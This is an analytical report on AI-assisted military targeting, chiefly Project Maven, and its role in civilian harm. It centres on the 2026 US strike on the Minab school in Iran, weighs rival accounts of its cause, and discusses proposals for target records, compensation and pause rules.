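Maven apparently supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus that cites Reuters. The commentary also cites the Washington Post for the claim that Maven and Claude turned planning that once took weeks into real-time operations.

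"Supported" could mean that Maven found a target nobody knew about, or that an officer used Maven to assign an aircraft to a site on a ten-year-old list. Only the first use would directly affect target identification.

By the Pentagon's count, American forces hit about 500 targets a day in the first four days and roughly 325 a day over the next 34. Many of the early targets probably came from existing lists, which is consistent with the slowdown.

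The total of about 13,000 reflects a pace that armed forces could clearly reach before AI, though with far larger targeting staffs. In its summary of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Air Force counted almost 20,000 aim points struck in about a month, without machine learning. The two counts aren't equivalent, because one target can have several aim points and the 2003 air war included a great deal of support for ground troops. Maven's clearest effect may have been to reduce the number of people who looked at each target.

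It is impossible to tell from the totals whether that led to more mistakes. In Somalia, nobody outside the military knows which strikes Maven aided. In Iran, Maven aided almost all the strikes, so there is no comparable group without it. Averages are also unreliable, because a few very deadly strikes can dominate them. The strike on a school in Minab reportedly killed more than 150 people, about twice Airwars' minimum for two years of strikes in Somalia.

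### The case that AI reduced harm

Supporters of these systems argue that they should be compared with what tired, frightened or vengeful people would have done under the same orders. One of Abraham's own sources, an officer who had lost people in the Hamas attack like everyone around him, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If officers choosing 37,000 targets by hand in October 2023 would have been wrong 20 per cent of the time, Lavender would have halved the number of mistaken targets.

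That is possible, and nobody has published an error rate for the officers that could refute it. But the comparison assumes that the army would have attacked just as many people without the software. The sources say it could not have, because investigating even one target was slow.

The Somali figures are also consistent with Maven having reduced harm. Looser rules should raise the number of deaths per strike. If the new rules alone would have raised it to 0.6, then Maven prevented about a dozen deaths by holding it at 0.52. The Airwars data fit that explanation about as well as the opposite one. Shabibi's finding of "no evidence" that Maven reduced harm is therefore correct, but it does not show that Maven failed to reduce harm.

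Official claims of a benefit come with very little data. In December 2023 the Israeli military said the Gospel was helping it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). By then Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, and the Health Ministry's death toll was a little under 19,000. The ratio of less than one death per target does not establish a benefit, because it falls whenever software adds empty buildings to the list, even if strikes on occupied ones are as deadly as before and total deaths keep rising. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but its reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures.

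The best evidence that AI helps is for narrower tasks, such as keeping a drone on the vehicle its pilot chose or noticing a shepherd who walks into view. Both could save lives in any war, but their effect on total harm would depend on whether commanders used the added accuracy to spare civilians or to approve strikes they would once have thought too risky.

Somalia could now provide a much better test than it did in 2017, but AFRICOM stopped publishing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The test would be better because Maven is more capable and American forces are striking more often. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that they carried out at least 104 airstrikes there in the first eleven months of 2026. That is more than nine a month, compared with about five in 2019.

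## Investigations of individual mistaken strikes

Unlike totals for a whole war, an inquiry into a single strike can sometimes explain why a missile hit the wrong place, because investigators can follow one building or vehicle from its first entry in a target file to the launch. The most important public case is the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. At least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school during lessons on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war.

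### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall built sometime between 2013 and 2016 cut it off from the rest of the compound, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, describes a 2018 satellite image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Amnesty International (2026) published an image from 1 December 2025 that shows people in front of the school. It also shows new gates and probable guard positions next door, so the Revolutionary Guard was evidently still using the rest of the compound.

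American planners apparently relied on an outdated database entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the main database of possible targets, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a program that was not linked to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. This account comes from a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

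A former DIA analyst has said that such neglect was normal. He said in a Sky documentary that the agency's rules required a fresh check of each developed target every three to five years, and that analysts regularly warned their superiors that they were falling behind (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*). He put the number of potential targets in Iran in the hundreds of thousands. Checking 200,000 sites in Iran alone once every five years would mean about 110 reviews a day.

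The New York Times reported that the planners' images were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, a year after the playground markings were visible from space. Even images that old might have exposed the mistake if somebody had examined them and asked whether the site was still military.

The file may also have contained a second error. According to Newser, planners had categorised the building as a factory, possibly confusing it with a nearby arms depot. The building had once been part of a naval base, but it may never have been a factory. A new photograph would probably reveal an outdated entry, but it would be less likely to reveal a wrong label, because an analyst who expects a factory may see one in the new image too. No public account explains how the same building came to have both descriptions.

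According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was out of date, and that commanders bypassed the warnings for reasons of "expediency". If that is right, the lost note of 2019 matters less than it first appears, because commanders had reason to think that some entries were wrong, even if they did not know which.

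US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets before the war. It is unclear whether this included vetting, which is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but 50 analysts could have reviewed 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day, spending half an hour on each.

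Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site, according to Erfan. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Even a team of ten could not have examined 1,000 targets thoroughly, but it might have searched for schools near the aim points in public records, such as the Iranian business listings where Reuters found the Minab school.

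A satellite image taken at 10.23 that morning shows the school and the naval compound intact. Iranian authorities reported the first strikes at about 10.45. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, at least six weapons hit the compound and a seventh appears to have hit the school directly. According to Erfan, two missiles hit the school and its grounds. Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school at the time, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

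Early reports put the death toll between 165 and 175. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026): 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports call the place a girls' school. A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted at least 156 dead, and Bloomberg reported that at least 123 of the victims were children.

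### Rival accounts of the cause

In March, people familiar with the campaign told Semafor that AI was not to blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the compound as a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance, probably from a list compiled over decades. The Los Angeles Times later reported on the missed note, and in September Bloomberg reported on an unpublished Pentagon review.

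| Account | Basis | What went wrong | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor (Albergotti) | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | None; AI would have been unlikely to make this error |
| Los Angeles Times (The Decoder) | Findings of investigators, and former officials | The 2019 note never reached the target database | A possible way to catch such errors in future |
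| Bloomberg (Erfan) | Officials involved in the unpublished review | Old intelligence and images, staff cuts, overreliance on AI | Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated data |

The Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg accounts may not be independent. The Decoder mentions that the DIA gave its response to Bloomberg, which suggests that the Los Angeles Times was carrying Bloomberg's reporting. If so, the two accounts count as one source for the 2019 note.

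The Semafor and Bloomberg accounts contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Neither reports that software labelled a school a military building. In Bloomberg's version, people relied on Maven to detect a problem in the file and it did not, which would be an error of omission. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", is overstated, because the officials named AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon itself has published nothing.

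The main disagreement is about what the officers would have done without Maven. Relying on it was a cause of the mistake if they would otherwise have compared the old entry with a recent image, but the software made little difference if they would have trusted the entry anyway. Bloomberg's sources say that "some" Centcom personnel expected the software to catch such errors, but they do not say that those people handled the Minab file. Albergotti adds that reviewers who noticed an anomaly could have requested a check by computer vision, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has said publicly whether they did, so it is quite possible that the school was hit partly because officers used too little AI.

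Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Erfan considers the change significant. It suggests that such a check was feasible, but companies often improve a product after an accident that was not the product's fault. If Palantir's description of the earlier version is right, the officers relied on a function the software did not have, and a little training might have corrected their misunderstanding.

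The legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey think the search for a single AI mistake misses the point. In their view, AI probably did not create the bad data, but it turned the data into strikes faster than people could check them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar view from former officials, who say the systems largely worked as programmed but the people may have been unable to keep up.

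This is plausible for the campaign as a whole, but harder to show for one building. Outdated files led to mistaken strikes long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which was on the target list as a warehouse. China had told the State Department about its move, but nobody had entered the new address in the military's database, according to *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*. The intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, was a few hundred yards away. The case resembles Minab closely enough to show that stale data and a missed correction can cause this kind of disaster by themselves.

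Defense Secretary Hegseth's staff cuts are also only a partial explanation, because the shortage of skilled analysts began long before them. Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

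Public evidence is strongest on the physical facts. Satellite images show a separate school, and video shows a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. The evidence for the outdated DIA entry comes from unnamed officials, but several news organisations have reported it. The effect of AI is still an inference. Accounts differ on which model produced targets. The Decoder says that Claude suggested about 1,000 on the first day, while Woodcock and Dorsey write that xAI's model Grok generated 2,000 in four days. Neither account says that the school was among those targets.

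### An inquiry without a published report

*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, reports that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible by 11 March. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that investigators would interview planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike. A general from outside Centcom led the investigation. Members of Congress say that he submitted a first version of the report in April and that Centcom has held it since, according to Egypt Independent.

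In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress that the inquiry was nearly finished and promised an unclassified version (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that month that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review of the strike. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report since.

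President Trump first blamed Iran. By June he was saying, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," and adding that nobody had done it on purpose. That comes close to an admission, but as of July his administration had not directly accepted blame, even though the military had evidence almost immediately, according to AP (2026).

The UN mission published its findings in September. It concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building itself and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission ruled out a stray missile aimed at the naval base next door. Anzalone's statement that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building" could be misread as saying that it deliberately attacked civilians. The mission named a different crime, an indiscriminate attack, and its finding is compatible with officers having believed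 the building was military.

The mission also judged that leaving the database uncorrected was worse than "mere negligence", but the State Department dismissed the whole report, according to Crust News. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already argued in March that the strike was not a "blameless mistake", because the laws of war require forces to take all feasible precautions. Outside investigators can make a strong case about the building and its history from images and witnesses, but can establish much less about what appeared on a screen at Centcom.

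### Barisha and a correct detection

By contrast, Maven may have worked as intended in a strike in Syria in October 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

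The men in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the result.

Maven's detection would count as a success in a standard accuracy test, because there really was a vehicle. The software could not detect that the men were bringing home coffee and pumpkin seeds. Somebody had to decide, in the dark and during a raid, whether they were a threat. But if Shabibi's account is right and nobody else would have noticed the vehicle, the two men would probably have survived without Maven. AI can therefore help cause a mistaken strike even when its output is correct. At Minab, by contrast, AI may have failed to prevent a strike that could easily have happened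 without it.

### Three fighters over Kuwait

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the Iran war, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15 fighters. No one died. Both governments called it friendly fire, but early accounts differed on which weapon was used. Anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had fired, while most commentators blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026).

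Which weapon was fired matters because the two explanations involve different software and different people. A Patriot battery classifies objects automatically, and its software contributed to the loss of a British aircraft in 2003. A fighter pilot relies on radar, identification signals, controllers and sometimes sight. If the F/A-18 fired, a fault in Patriot's classification would matter only if someone had passed the battery's output to the pilot.

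Even a Patriot launch would not establish that AI was involved, since the system identified targets automatically long before modern machine learning. New Lines Magazine mentions AI in its headline but offers no evidence that it played a part in the shootdown. A retired service member who had served in Kuwait told the magazine that aircraft normally answer an electronic request to identify themselves. The loss of three aircraft within minutes suggests a shared fault, perhaps in those signals or in how someone had labelled the whole formation. One person could also have made a single wrong judgement and fired three times. Until investigators publish the launch records, the shootdown is evidence that identification failed, but not that AI caused the failure.

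### "No way of knowing"

A death in Iraq shows how hard it can be to establish even whether AI was used in a strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's image recognition helped find targets for the strikes. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whose family said he was standing metres away.

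The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When journalists asked about AI, a Centcom spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Both statements appear in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

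Both statements could be literally true. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine what technology was used to choose the target. If the file has no place to record whether Maven suggested the car, an investigator will find no indication of AI even if Maven did suggest it. The first statement is therefore very weak evidence that people chose the target unaided. Moore's remark is also weak evidence about this car, because she was speaking about the operation as a whole.

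Proof that Maven had found the car would not explain the error. The car might have been the planners' intended target, in which case the mistake was firing when a bystander was close. Better vehicle recognition would not have prevented that, though software that detected a pedestrian might have.

Even a thorough inquiry does not always settle why a mistaken strike happened. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) writes that the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 mainly because its combat system had mislabelled the aircraft and the crew deferred to it. Navy investigators found from the system's recordings that it had tracked the airliner correctly, but the recordings could not show why the crew misreported what the aircraft was doing.

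### What one inquiry can establish

A good inquiry can establish the order of events and who saw what. With modern software, investigators could also rerun the system. They could load the version of Maven in use on 28 February with the data it held that morning, check whether the Minab entry carried any warning, then add the analyst's 2019 note and run it again. This would show what the software could have displayed, but not whether a tired officer would have read it. It would be possible only if the Pentagon has kept both the old software and the data.

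Interviews are less reliable, because witnesses know how the strike ended and have their own interests. A commander may prefer to blame the software, a supplier may prefer to blame the data, and an intelligence agency may prefer to blame the commander. Most of the public evidence on Minab comes from unnamed people describing failures in offices other than their own.

The cases also need different remedies. Dating each entry and linking databases would help with stale data. Catching a wrong label would require someone to identify the building from another source before seeing the label. At Barisha, the commander needed more time or information about who was in the vehicle. Preventing skipped checks depends partly on staffing and partly on rules, since a commander who may lawfully skip vetting will be tempted to do so when the pace is fastest.

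None of these inquiries can produce an error rate. Minab is one known mistake among about 13,000 strikes, so the rate of wrong targets was at least 0.008 per cent, but that minimum is almost useless. Investigators came to Minab because so many children died there. Probably nobody would have investigated a strike that destroyed an empty shed planners had listed as an arms depot.

Investigating more harmful strikes would not show how often strikes hit the wrong target. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification had caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. That figure is very useful for deciding which problem to work on first, but it is a share of harmful strikes, not of all strikes. To estimate a rate, the Pentagon would have to examine strikes chosen at random, including ones that seemed to go well. Even if it found no wrong targets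 among 300 such strikes, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about 1 per cent, by the rule of three.

### Disclosure, redress and a pause

The simplest proposal is to publish the Minab report, as lawmakers have demanded and Cooper promised. A more lasting reform would be to attach a record to every target, showing which software suggested or ranked it, how old each piece of intelligence was, and who checked it. With such a record for the strike that killed al-Rawi, Centcom could have answered the journalists' question quickly. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence, according to Airwars.

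Officers would have good reason to object to publishing these records, which could teach an enemy how to avoid detection. But militaries could still record the details in secret and let inspectors with security clearances read them. The age of the newest image would be far more informative than a notice that AI was involved, and at Minab it might have prompted someone to look again.

Crootof is more concerned with redress. Criminal law rightly requires intent or something close to it, so the victims of an accident usually get nothing. She proposes a way to compensate them and hold governments to account. Her proposal avoids the argument over whether AI was to blame, since the family's loss is the same either way. Al-Rawi's relatives received a letter of condolence but, according to his brother, no compensation from the United States. Under her proposal, though, a government might come to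 treat payments as a routine cost of fast targeting, particularly if they are small compared with the price of a missile.

Some critics also want a "civilian stop rule", which America's AI war lacks according to the title of the Foreign Policy in Focus commentary on Maven. Such a rule might require a force to suspend an AI system after a strike that killed many civilians, as aviation regulators sometimes ground a type of aircraft after a crash. The deaths themselves would have to trigger the suspension, because waiting for proof that AI was at fault would delay it much too long. Nine months after Minab, the public still lacks that proof.

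Albergotti argues against reacting this way. He notes that single accidents helped end the self-driving programmes of Uber and General Motors, even though, in his view, automated cars have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. A pause in AI targeting could likewise push officers back to slower, more error-prone methods. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because companies and regulators can count crashes per mile driven, but nobody has published a count of wrong targets per strike with and without AI. Still, he is right that one terrible case does not show which method is safer. Turning off Maven also would not have removed the school from the DIA's database.

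A narrower pause would address the fault that investigators reported. After a strike like Minab, a force could suspend attacks on fixed, pre-planned targets whose files nobody had checked within the DIA's limit of three to five years, while continuing to strike targets it had recently confirmed. Commanders would probably resist even this, because if the former DIA analyst is right about the state of the files, the rule could have removed much of the target list on the second day of the war.
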